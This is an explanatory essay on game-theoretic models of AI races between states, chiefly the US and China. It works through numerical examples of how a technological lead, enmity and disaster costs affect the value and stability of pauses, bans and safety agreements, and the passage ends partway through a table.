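# Does a lead in AI make cooperation with rival states more or less valuable?

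## What can a state that leads in AI gain by cooperating with a rival?

An AI race is a competition between states to be first with AI systems powerful enough to shift the balance of power between them. Economists and political scientists who model such races usually work with two states, a leader and a laggard. The lead, or gap, is the difference in capability or knowledge between them, and Δ stands for its size. The leader can race on, slow down together with the laggard, or share some of its technical work. A state with a big lead has a great deal to lose if the race ends badly, so a deal could be useful to it even though it might seem to have little need for one.

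Private firms build most of the leading systems, so a state's lead depends on its ability to draw on the technology of firms under its jurisdiction. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) points out that the United States can nationalise technology that matters to its security, that China's government and technology sector already have close ties, and that any state can slow the spread of discoveries with export controls. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which people play governments and AI companies. Firms typically sided with their own state. Treating a state and its firms as one player is still a simplification, because the firms have their own commercial interests.

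The United States and China are the usual example because they make the most powerful AI models, with China slightly behind, according to a September 2026 Straits Times report, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Some game-theoretic models have firms as players instead of states. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking companies, though they think their results might also apply to US-China competition.

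### What each side can win and lose

When a state spends more effort on safety, it reduces the chance of disaster but also its own chance of winning the race. This is called the safety-performance trade-off. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) illustrates it with the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. Waiting would have been safer, but it would have given Germany more time, and the Americans did not know how far Germany had got.

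A shared disaster is an accident or loss of control that harms both states, whichever of them caused it. A burning atmosphere would have been an extreme case, killing Germans and Americans alike. The influenza epidemic of 1977–78 is a milder example. Genetic sequencing suggests that the virus came from a research laboratory, and it made people ill in countries that had no part in the research.

Enmity, η, measures how much worse a state considers a safe win by its rival than a safe win of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues set the value of a state's own safe win at 1 and the value of a disaster at 0, so a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η. If the rival is a close ally, η might be 0.1, and losing to it is only slightly worse than winning. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI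 Race*, expresses maximum enmity, where defeat is at least as bad as catastrophe. On this scale, disaster cannot be worse than defeat by a mortal enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and let the harm from a disaster exceed anything a state could gain by winning.

Decisiveness is how strongly a small advantage in performance determines who wins. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell what an extra year of effort would achieve, so decisiveness was low, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government invested heavily in the bomb.

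Emery-Xu and colleagues put this into a formula. Let d be the leader's performance minus the laggard's, after each has given up some performance for safety, and let m be decisiveness. The leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m·d)).

When d is 0.2, the leader wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 98 percent of the time if m is 20. When m is 0, the leader wins half the time, no matter how good its technology is.

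### The value of cooperation

The value of cooperation is a state's expected payoff under an agreement minus its expected payoff in the race that would happen without one. "Expected" means an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the leader's expected payoff adds two cases together, the one where it wins safely and the one where the laggard does:

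U = s·P + (1 − η)·s′·(1 − P).

Here s is the probability that the leader's technology works without disaster if the leader wins, and s′ is the corresponding probability for the laggard.

A lead can change both terms of the subtraction. As an invented example, suppose η is 0.5, both states are equally safe, and an agreement would eliminate the risk of disaster.

| Case | Leader's payoff in the race | Leader's payoff under the agreement | Value of cooperation to the leader |
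|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead: 60% chance of winning, race 70% safe | 0.560 | 0.800 | 0.240 |
| Large lead: 90% chance of winning, race still 70% safe | 0.665 | 0.950 | 0.285 |
| Large lead: 90% chance of winning, race now 90% safe | 0.855 | 0.950 | 0.095 |
| As above, but the agreement lets the laggard catch up until the leader's chance is 60% | 0.855 | 0.800 | −0.055 |

If the race stays as dangerous as before, a bigger lead makes an agreement more valuable to the leader, because the leader has more to lose. If the lead itself makes the race safer, the agreement loses most of that value. If the agreement gives the lead away, the leader does better without it. The laggard would gain 0.205 from that last agreement and would sign it, but a deal has to benefit both sides.

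The value of a deal also depends heavily on what would happen without one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, a Chinese promise not to race is worth less to Washington than American rhetoric implies. But they add that talk of a race could push China into one, which would make the promise valuable.

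### Five things called cooperation

The word covers arrangements with very different prices.

The leader gives up the least when it exchanges information about incidents. Each side tells the other when an AI system has failed badly, so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. The leader loses some secrecy about its own failures and gets early warning of its rival's. The United States proposed such a notification system to China in September 2026. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends incident reporting as a safer subject than technical work. It also considers it a subject on which the United States could learn from China, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required incident reporting. Even so, details can leak. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for government AI safety institutes,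 separates information to share by default from information that requires a case-by-case decision or strong trust between the parties. Careless sharing could spread capabilities or damage relations with the companies that supplied the information.

A leading state that shares research on keeping AI systems under control lowers the chance that a rival's system causes a disaster for everyone. It also gives up technical insight, some of which may make the rival's systems more capable as well as safer. The standard precedent for such sharing is the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) attributes this to a clear benefit for both sides and to the simplicity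 of the early devices, which American experts could explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Sharing capabilities means giving the laggard technology it wants for its own sake. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons help others with civilian nuclear power, and the others promise not to build bombs. Stafford and Trager propose a similar exchange for AI, in which the leader would give up part of its lead and the laggard would show restraint in the most dangerous research. Sharing would also save the laggard from repeating discoveries the leader has already made and tested, and the mistakes made along the way.

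A leader that accepts a limit or slowdown gives up months or years in which it might have finished first, but it gains time for safety research to catch up, and its rival stops trying to overtake it. A limit can cover AI development as a whole or something narrower, such as the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the US and China agreed in November 2024 should stay under human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out stages, from monitoring and information exchange between the two countries to commitments and limits that each can verify.

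Building systems jointly requires the largest concession from a leader, because it gives up exclusive control of the result. In return, it gets the partner's money and expertise, and a close view of the partner's work. The United States and Russia have shared the International Space Station on these terms, and rival powers split the cost of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that is years behind schedule. A joint project with allies, by contrast, is meant to put them further ahead of the rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for an American-led partnership of allied states and companies, partly because it would have a clear lead over everyone else.

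### Deals without a court

A promise to slow down is unreliable if the other side does better by breaking it. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Roussel and colleagues explain the idea with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would each rather sit together than alone. If both go to the same shop, neither gains by leaving alone. Meeting at either shop is therefore an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one the friends will end up in. Similarly, if two states each expect the other to race, neither may gain by stopping alone, even when both would prefer that both stop.

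Companies in one country can get round this with a contract, because a court will punish whoever breaks it. States have no court above them, so they need a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps because breaking it would restart a race that leaves it worse off. The threat of a race works only if the injured side notices the breach while it can still race.

Stafford and Trager show why a leader cannot simply pay a laggard to stay out of the race. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can keep the money and continue racing. If it pays in instalments, its lead grows every year, until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse at the start. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Sharing technology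 can succeed where payment fails, because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

### Two opposing intuitions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead lets the United States "cash in" part of it for safety when the moment comes. A state two years ahead can spend one year on testing and still win, while a state level with its rival cannot spare a month. In an early 2025 interview summarised in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also argued for keeping a two-year lead through export controls and using part of it for safeguards. On this view, a deal gives the leader nothing it cannot provide for itself and requires it to give up secrets and time.

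Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is extremely high, the leader's safety level is its lead, Δ, divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.25, while a lead of 0.8 gives complete safety without any agreement.

But in that limit the better performer always wins, so a reckless laggard never gets to use what it has built. If the laggard could win by luck, or its experiments could cause a disaster along the way, the leader's own care no longer protects it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a very hostile laggard close behind the leader may gamble on a risky technology to get ahead. The laggard could also turn to force. In *Intelligence Rising*, the losing bloc often took military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A leader on the verge of winning has the most to lose from either,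 and also the most to offer, since it holds the tested technology and perhaps the safety methods that the laggard lacks. Rendall and colleagues add that the leader may never use its lead to work on safety. They see joint safety research as a hedge, because it makes whoever builds the technology first more likely to know how to control it.

Amodei has come to hold parts of both views. In a September 2026 essay, he warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales, but he also wrote that slowing AI down worldwide would require China's cooperation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). These positions are compatible because, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out, a state can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.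 China may not see it that way. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

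## Is the AI race between states a prisoner's dilemma?

Opponents of an AI treaty often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept quiet than if both talked. On this account, the United States would prefer that neither country race, but if China held back, the United States would race anyway because it could then win easily. China would reason the same way, so a treaty would fail as soon as the two had signed it.

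Other writers think the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which a state prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and races only if it expects the rival to race. If they are right, proof that the rival is complying with a treaty is enough to persuade a state to comply too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the state would still race to exploit the rival's restraint.

### What separates the two games

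A simplified version of the model by Roussel and colleagues can produce both games. Two states can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing the race is worth 0. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a shared disaster, in which each state loses C, and pausing carries no risk. A state that races always beats a state that pauses. If both race or both pause, each wins half the time. The pause is temporary, so someone still builds the technology eventually.

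Suppose C is 1, so disaster is worse than losing by as much as losing is worse than winning. The first payoff in each cell goes to the state choosing the row.

| C = 1 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.15, 0.70 |
| **State races** | 0.70, −0.15 | 0.275, 0.275 |

A state that races against a pausing rival wins for certain but takes the 15 percent risk, so it gets 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, more than the 0.50 it would get by pausing. Racing is also better if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.275 each, though each would get 0.50 if both paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

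Now let C be 4.

| C = 4 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.60, 0.25 |
| **State races** | 0.25, −0.60 | −0.175, −0.175 |

A state now does better by pausing if its rival pauses, but still does better by racing if its rival races. This makes the game a trust dilemma, in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria and both states prefer the pause.

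If a rival races, a state's best response is to race too, however high C is. The rival has already exposed both states to the 15 percent risk, so pausing would only give up the chance of winning. C matters when the rival pauses, because the state's own choice then determines whether both face that risk.

A state keeps to a mutual pause if disaster is bad enough to outweigh the better odds it would get by cheating. The pause gives it its ordinary chance of winning, and cheating gives it 0.85 − 0.15C. It therefore prefers the pause when

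C > (0.85 − its own chance of winning) / 0.15.

For two level states, the threshold for C is 2.33, but this depends heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. They also note that median estimates for human extinction are often nearer 5 percent, which would raise the threshold to 9. The threshold also rises if a pause leaves some risk. If pausing only cuts the risk from 15 percent to 5, the threshold is 3.75.

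### What a lead does to each side's temptation

Suppose the leader would win with probability q = 0.8 if both states acted alike. The leader's threshold falls to 0.33, because it would probably win anyway and has little to gain by cheating. The laggard's threshold rises to 4.33, because cheating on a pause would raise its chance of winning from 20 percent to 100 percent.

At a C of 3, two evenly matched states can sustain a pause, because C is above the threshold of 2.33 for each of them. They can't if one is an 80 percent leader, because the laggard would cheat and the leader, knowing this, would race. Yet relative to a mutual race, a pause is worth 0.57 to the leader, compared with 0.525 to an evenly matched state. So in this example a lead makes cooperation more valuable to the leader but harder to achieve. The laggard would gain 0.20 by cheating, and the leader could give it that much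 and still benefit from the pause, if it could find a form of compensation that the laggard trusted.

The full model of Roussel and colleagues drops the assumption that a racer always beats a pauser. It has four variables:

- the lead, Δ;
- the winner's advantage, which enters the payoffs just as enmity does, so η stands for it here;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C;
- technological uncertainty, σ.

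If both states act alike, the earlier formula gives the leader's chance of winning, q, with Δ as the difference in performance and decisiveness equal to 1/σ. In practice, σ measures how much luck affects the result, because one of the two states always wins in the model. Roussel and colleagues instead describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Racing against a paused rival has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of capability.

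Two thresholds then determine which outcomes are stable. The laggard will keep to a mutual pause if disaster is costly enough to outweigh its improved chance of winning:

C > (η / 0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · q − 1.

The leader will pause even while the laggard races if

C > (0.85η / 0.15) · (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) · (1 − q) − 1.

When η is 1 and σ is 0.1, a case Roussel and colleagues call "informed enemies", the formulas give the following ranges of C. The names in the headings are also theirs.

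| Leader's chance if both act alike | Both race (Preemption) | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 70% | below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | never | above 4.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

In subversion, the leader is far enough ahead to give up some of its chance of winning for safety, and the laggard takes advantage by racing. For the 90 percent leader with C at 2, pausing while the laggard races still gives it a 67 percent chance of winning. The chance of disaster falls from 15 percent to 5, because disaster can now happen only if the laggard wins. The leader's payoff is 0.57 if it pauses and 0.47 if it races. When the leader pauses, the laggard has a 10 percent chance of winning if it also pauses and a 33 percent chance if it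 races, so it races.

Roussel and colleagues say that states are most tempted to sprint when they are evenly matched, but their formulas give a more mixed picture. Evenly matched states can get stuck in a race at any C up to 8.9, a wider range than for unequal states. They can also sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 1.6, which is lower than unequal states need. Between 1.6 and 8.9 either outcome is possible, so parity makes the result depend on what each state expects of the other.

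An article in Lawfare argues that near-parity should make the race less intense, because each country then has to take seriously the possibility of losing, which makes racing less attractive to a country that dislikes risk. This is a good argument for a treaty between equals but a poor one for stopping alone, since a state that drops out makes its own defeat more likely.

### How much is winning worth?

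The thresholds fall if losing is less bad. When neither state is ahead, lowering η from 1 to 0.7 reduces the C needed for a stable pause from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling σ has nearly the same effect.

There is a serious case that η is below 1 for nuclear powers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (usually defined as AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) would not end nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other's weapons. A state could not test a disarming first strike in the real world, and its target could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a weapon. If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race would still be too dangerous to invade. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points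 out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain the ability to disarm it may still attack to prevent that.

C is also a matter of belief, and nobody has measured it for the governments concerned. Roussel and colleagues think it is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, an American poll in which 61 percent saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that worry has spread, but signing a declaration demands almost nothing of a government. It doesn't establish whether Washington or Beijing would give up a likely victory to avoid a 15 percent risk.

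Some models leave disaster out of a state's payoff. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. If safety work slows capability growth, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both sides cut safety to the minimum. The reasoning is that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) is a later one. That may well describe how security officials think. But a state that gives disaster no weight will always want to race, so the model can't show that states that fear disaster would do the same.

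### A pause is different from a ban

In the examples so far, cooperation means building superintelligence later and more safely, but it could also mean never building it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, analyses a deal never to build. If neither state builds, nothing changes and both get 0. A state that builds alone either wins or causes a disaster. If disaster is C times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a trust dilemma when the probability of disaster exceeds 1 / (1 + C). That threshold is 10 percent when C is 9, and 1 percent when C is 99.

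The lead does not appear in that formula, because a lone builder wins whether it started ahead or behind, and a ban gives leader and laggard the same payoff. But the lead affects whether the leader wants a ban. Suppose losing is worth −1 and the risk is again 15 percent. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 0.51 − 0.15C from a mutual race, so it prefers the race to a ban whenever C is below 3.4. A state with an even chance expects −0.15C, so it always prefers the ban.

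This gives a leader reason to favor a temporary pause and oppose a permanent ban. As the likely winner, it gains the most from a pause, which keeps the prize and makes it safer to collect, and loses the most from a ban, which takes the prize away.

Game theorists call a game a deadlock when both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is no dilemma and no gain from cooperating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such payoffs in each round of a laboratory game, giving each player 2 if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Playing unsafely also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. If the maximum risk is above about 13 percent, mutual safety gives both players a higher payoff over the whole game, although the unsafe move remains tempting in every round. People who expect large benefits from AI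 and little danger are in effect describing a deadlock.

One reader of the LessWrong post objected that the gain from winning might be as large as the loss from a disaster, because fast progress could let an ageing leader live almost indefinitely. The author replied that government decision-makers aren't taking life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might be. If government decision-makers began to, C would fall relative to the value of winning and the thresholds would be harder to reach.

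### Choosing once and choosing repeatedly

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a more general one-shot game. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, even if the slower country comes first.

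The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone is greater than the shared cost:

(0.5 − x) · (A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the left side is 2.4. Each country then accelerates whatever the other does if c is below 2.4, but if c is above 2.4, mutual restraint is an equilibrium as well as the mutual race. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and it has the structure of a trust dilemma. Despite the title of their report, they don't claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. They don't study a lead either, but they list unequal payoffs as an extension for later work.

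In the repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Because nobody knows when that will be, they can agree to a "grim trigger": both keep to the baseline pace, and if either accelerates, both accelerate for good. This agreement would fail if both knew which round was the last. Each would accelerate in that round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

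The agreement holds when the long-term returns from restraint exceed what a country can grab by cheating once. Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and g the gain from accelerating alone, 2.4 in the example above. Let k be how much more each country earns per round from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration. Let j be how much more a lone accelerator earns in a round than it would if both accelerated. The condition is

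c + k · p / (1 − p) > (1 − p) · g + p · j.

With the invented values c = 1, k = 0.2 and j = 0.5, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the left side is 2.8 and the right side 0.69, so the agreement holds. If the chance is 50 percent, the left side is 1.20 and the right side 1.45, and the agreement collapses because a country that expects AGI soon has little future cooperation to lose. Abraham and colleagues keep the probability constant, but if it rises as the technology improves, an agreement could work for years and then fail shortly before AGI arrives.

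The result also requires k to be positive, meaning that countries gain more during development from being careful than from racing each other. This is plausible if haste causes damaging accidents, but less plausible if faster AI progress mainly brings faster growth.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), finds less hope in repetition. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds possible AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes competition fiercer. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Repetition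 can therefore help or hurt cooperation, depending on the payoffs in each round. In both RAND papers, states escape the race mainly because they share a danger.

### Why a worse disaster may not stop a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even this option is unavailable once a race is under way. In the model, two equal states watch the value of the prize, V, change over time, and each decides when to deploy its AI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins the prize if the system is safe, which has probability s. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a loss C. The follower may receive a share z of a safe prize, but Tan expects z to be close to zero.

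Suppose I is 10, s is 0.85, C is 200 and z is 0. (C is now in the same units as the prize.) The expected loss from disaster is 0.15 × 200 = 30. The state that deploys first gets 0.85V − 30 − 10, and the follower gets −30. The 30 appears on both sides and cancels out. Going first is better as soon as V exceeds 11.8, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 47.1. In general, the two thresholds are

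V = I / (s · (1 − 2z)) for going first to beat following, and

V = (I + (1 − s) · C) / (s · (1 − z)) for deployment to be worth its risks.

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". At a prize of 30, which falls inside it, the first state to deploy expects −14.5, which is still better than the follower's −30. If C, the harm from a disaster, doubles to 400, the lower threshold stays at 11.8 and the upper one rises to 82.4. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes at which states deploy against their own interests, and it doesn't deter any state from deploying.

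Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. A state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to go first, which is to prevent the more dangerous deployment. With safety probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, this "saviour premium" is worth 0.10 × C, or 20 in the example, more than the cost of building the system. Tan therefore doubts that a limited accident would make states more careful, unless it led them to change the payoffs.

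The same cancellation occurs in Abraham and colleagues' model, so this doesn't contradict them. If one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so c gives the second country no reason to hold back. This is also why racing was the best reply to racing in both payoff tables above. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, whereas his model takes the rival's acceleration as given. His model therefore describes the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma, in which both countries race, without ruling out the good one, in which both hold back.

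The cancellation also requires that a state's own racing add nothing to the danger. According to the LessWrong post, the results change if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster. Each additional racer then increases the risk, and if the risk is high enough, a state does best to pause whatever its rival does.

A large lead offers another way out of the suicide region. If the leader can confirm that the laggard won't be able to deploy for a long time, it can wait until deployment is worth the risk without worrying about being second. But Tan warns that the laggard may rush out an unsafe system of its own if it sees that the leader is close to finishing.

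Tan's remedies are to fine whoever deploys an unsafe system, or to share the prize. The fine would have to be twice C, and no authority could collect it from a superpower. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 43 percent of the prize would delay deployment until deploying benefited the two states taken together. But Tan also assumes that the winner will dominate the loser in every domain, which is what makes the race so fierce. A state with that much power could refuse to share, so its promise would be hard to believe.

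### Does the name of the game matter?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Anything that powerful would be catastrophic if its owner lost control of it, and rivals might go to war to stop it from being built. A state that understands this should prefer not to build superintelligence if it is confident that nobody else will. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) also questions whether going fast is good even for a selfish racer.

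The usual reply is that governments will never have that confidence. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a case where Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other's success more. Each then races as it would in a prisoner's dilemma, so the better equilibrium matters only in theory.

The strength of this reply depends on how confident a state must be that its rival will pause too. In the simplified example, with C at 2.5, just above the threshold for level states, pausing is the better bet only if a state is at least 94 percent sure, and no inspection system is likely to provide that much confidence. The required confidence falls to 63 percent with C at 4 and to 27 percent with C at 10. The sceptics are therefore right about governments that consider disaster only just bad enough to avoid, but not about those that consider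 it much worse than defeat.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the worse the race is compared with mutual restraint, the less reliable inspections have to be. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

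They also give an example that points the other way. In the example, the United States believes that it could build superintelligence with a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if America doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control, so it builds, because 10 percent is less than 20. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. This threshold is much higher than the one in the payoff table because American success has no drawbacks in this example, whereas in the table even a successful race is worth far less than restraint.

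States need less confidence in each other to make less ambitious deals. In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong also call US-China competition a stag hunt, but one of the gains they want from cooperation is preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. A state loses far less by sharing a warning and getting nothing back than by pausing AI development while its rival continues. The United States and China could therefore be in a trust dilemma over crisis communication and a prisoner's dilemma over a pause.

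## Does a larger lead make the race safer?

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a fixed 15 percent risk of disaster, however far ahead the leader is. If the leader can choose how careful to be, its lead may change that risk, and therefore how much it would gain from an agreement. In one model of that choice, a larger lead makes the race safer, and a large enough lead removes the leader's need for an agreement. In another, a lead over a bitter and fairly capable rival can make the race far more dangerous than a tie would.

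### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues later extended. Each state has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The state with the highest capability minus safety always wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of a safe win and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. As before, a state values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − η and a disaster at 0. We assume for now that each state knows the other's capability.

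The lead, Δ, is in the same units as safety. A leader with a lead of 1 could choose complete safety and still match a rival that took no precautions. If complete safety would delay a project by a year, a lead of 0.2 is about ten weeks.

Suppose the lead is 0.2, η is 0.8 and both states start out completely safe. The leader would win, which is worth only 0.2 to the laggard. If the laggard cuts its safety to just under 0.8, it wins instead and gets almost 0.8. The leader can get back in front with a very small cut of its own, the laggard cuts again, and so on. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet. It stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.25. To overtake then, the laggard would have to cut its safety below 0.05, so winning would be worth less than 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the laggard gains nothing from another cut.

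The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − η)·s. The laggard is therefore unwilling to undercut the leader when

(1 − η)·s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/η.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/η, capped at 1. The laggard chooses (1 − η) times the leader's level, which puts it just behind the leader. If the laggard were more careful, the leader could be more careful too, and the laggard would again be tempted to undercut it on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that two states' choices approach these levels as decisiveness grows without limit.

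If the two states signed a binding agreement to be completely safe, the leader would still finish first, so it would get 1 and the laggard 0.2. The last column of the table shows how much the laggard could gain by secretly cutting its safety just enough to win.

| Lead (η = 0.8) | Leader's safety in the race | Laggard's safety in the race | Value of agreement to leader | Value of agreement to laggard | Laggard's gain from cheating |
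|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here a lead is a substitute for an agreement. A leader that is 0.8 ahead is already completely safe, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement. A leader that is 0.2 ahead would gain a lot from one, but the laggard is also most tempted to cheat at that point. The leader has no reason to cheat, because it wins anyway.

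This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea that a leader can use part of its lead for safety, but the leader can spend even more time on safety than the length of its lead. If complete safety takes a year, a leader ten weeks ahead spends 13 weeks on precautions. It can do so because the laggard gets some benefit if the leader wins safely, and won't accept an almost certain disaster to prevent that. Against a mortal enemy (η = 1), the leader can spend only the ten weeks it has.

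Only the ratio of the lead, Δ, to enmity, η, matters, so halving enmity makes the race safer by as much as doubling the lead does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But enmity depends partly on the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals wouldn't cut many corners to be first with a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. If losing the AI race could leave a state defenceless, η may stay high however well the two governments get on.

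High enmity also removes the laggard's reason to want a deal. When η is 1, the laggard considers a safe victory by the leader no better than a disaster, so the agreement is worth nothing to it, whatever the size of the lead.

With more than two competitors, the lead that matters is the one over second place. A state far ahead of one rival but barely ahead of another can't take many safety precautions without risking its lead. Extra competitors tend to shrink the lead over second place. If each competitor's capability is a random number between 0 and η, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent with two competitors and 83 percent with five.

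### When the better performer can lose

The results so far depend on the best performer being certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which luck plays a part. Two evenly matched states then don't drive each other's safety down to 0, because a further cut only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. With decisiveness m, their payoffs imply that each state chooses a safety level of 2/(m·η), up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.8 and m is 5, a value they call moderate, the safety level is 0.5.

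No such simple formula exists for unequal states, but the model can be solved numerically. The agreement again requires complete safety, and η is still 0.8.

| Lead (m = 5) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster | Value of agreement to leader | Value of agreement to laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 47% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
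| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 12% | 0.18 | −0.04 |

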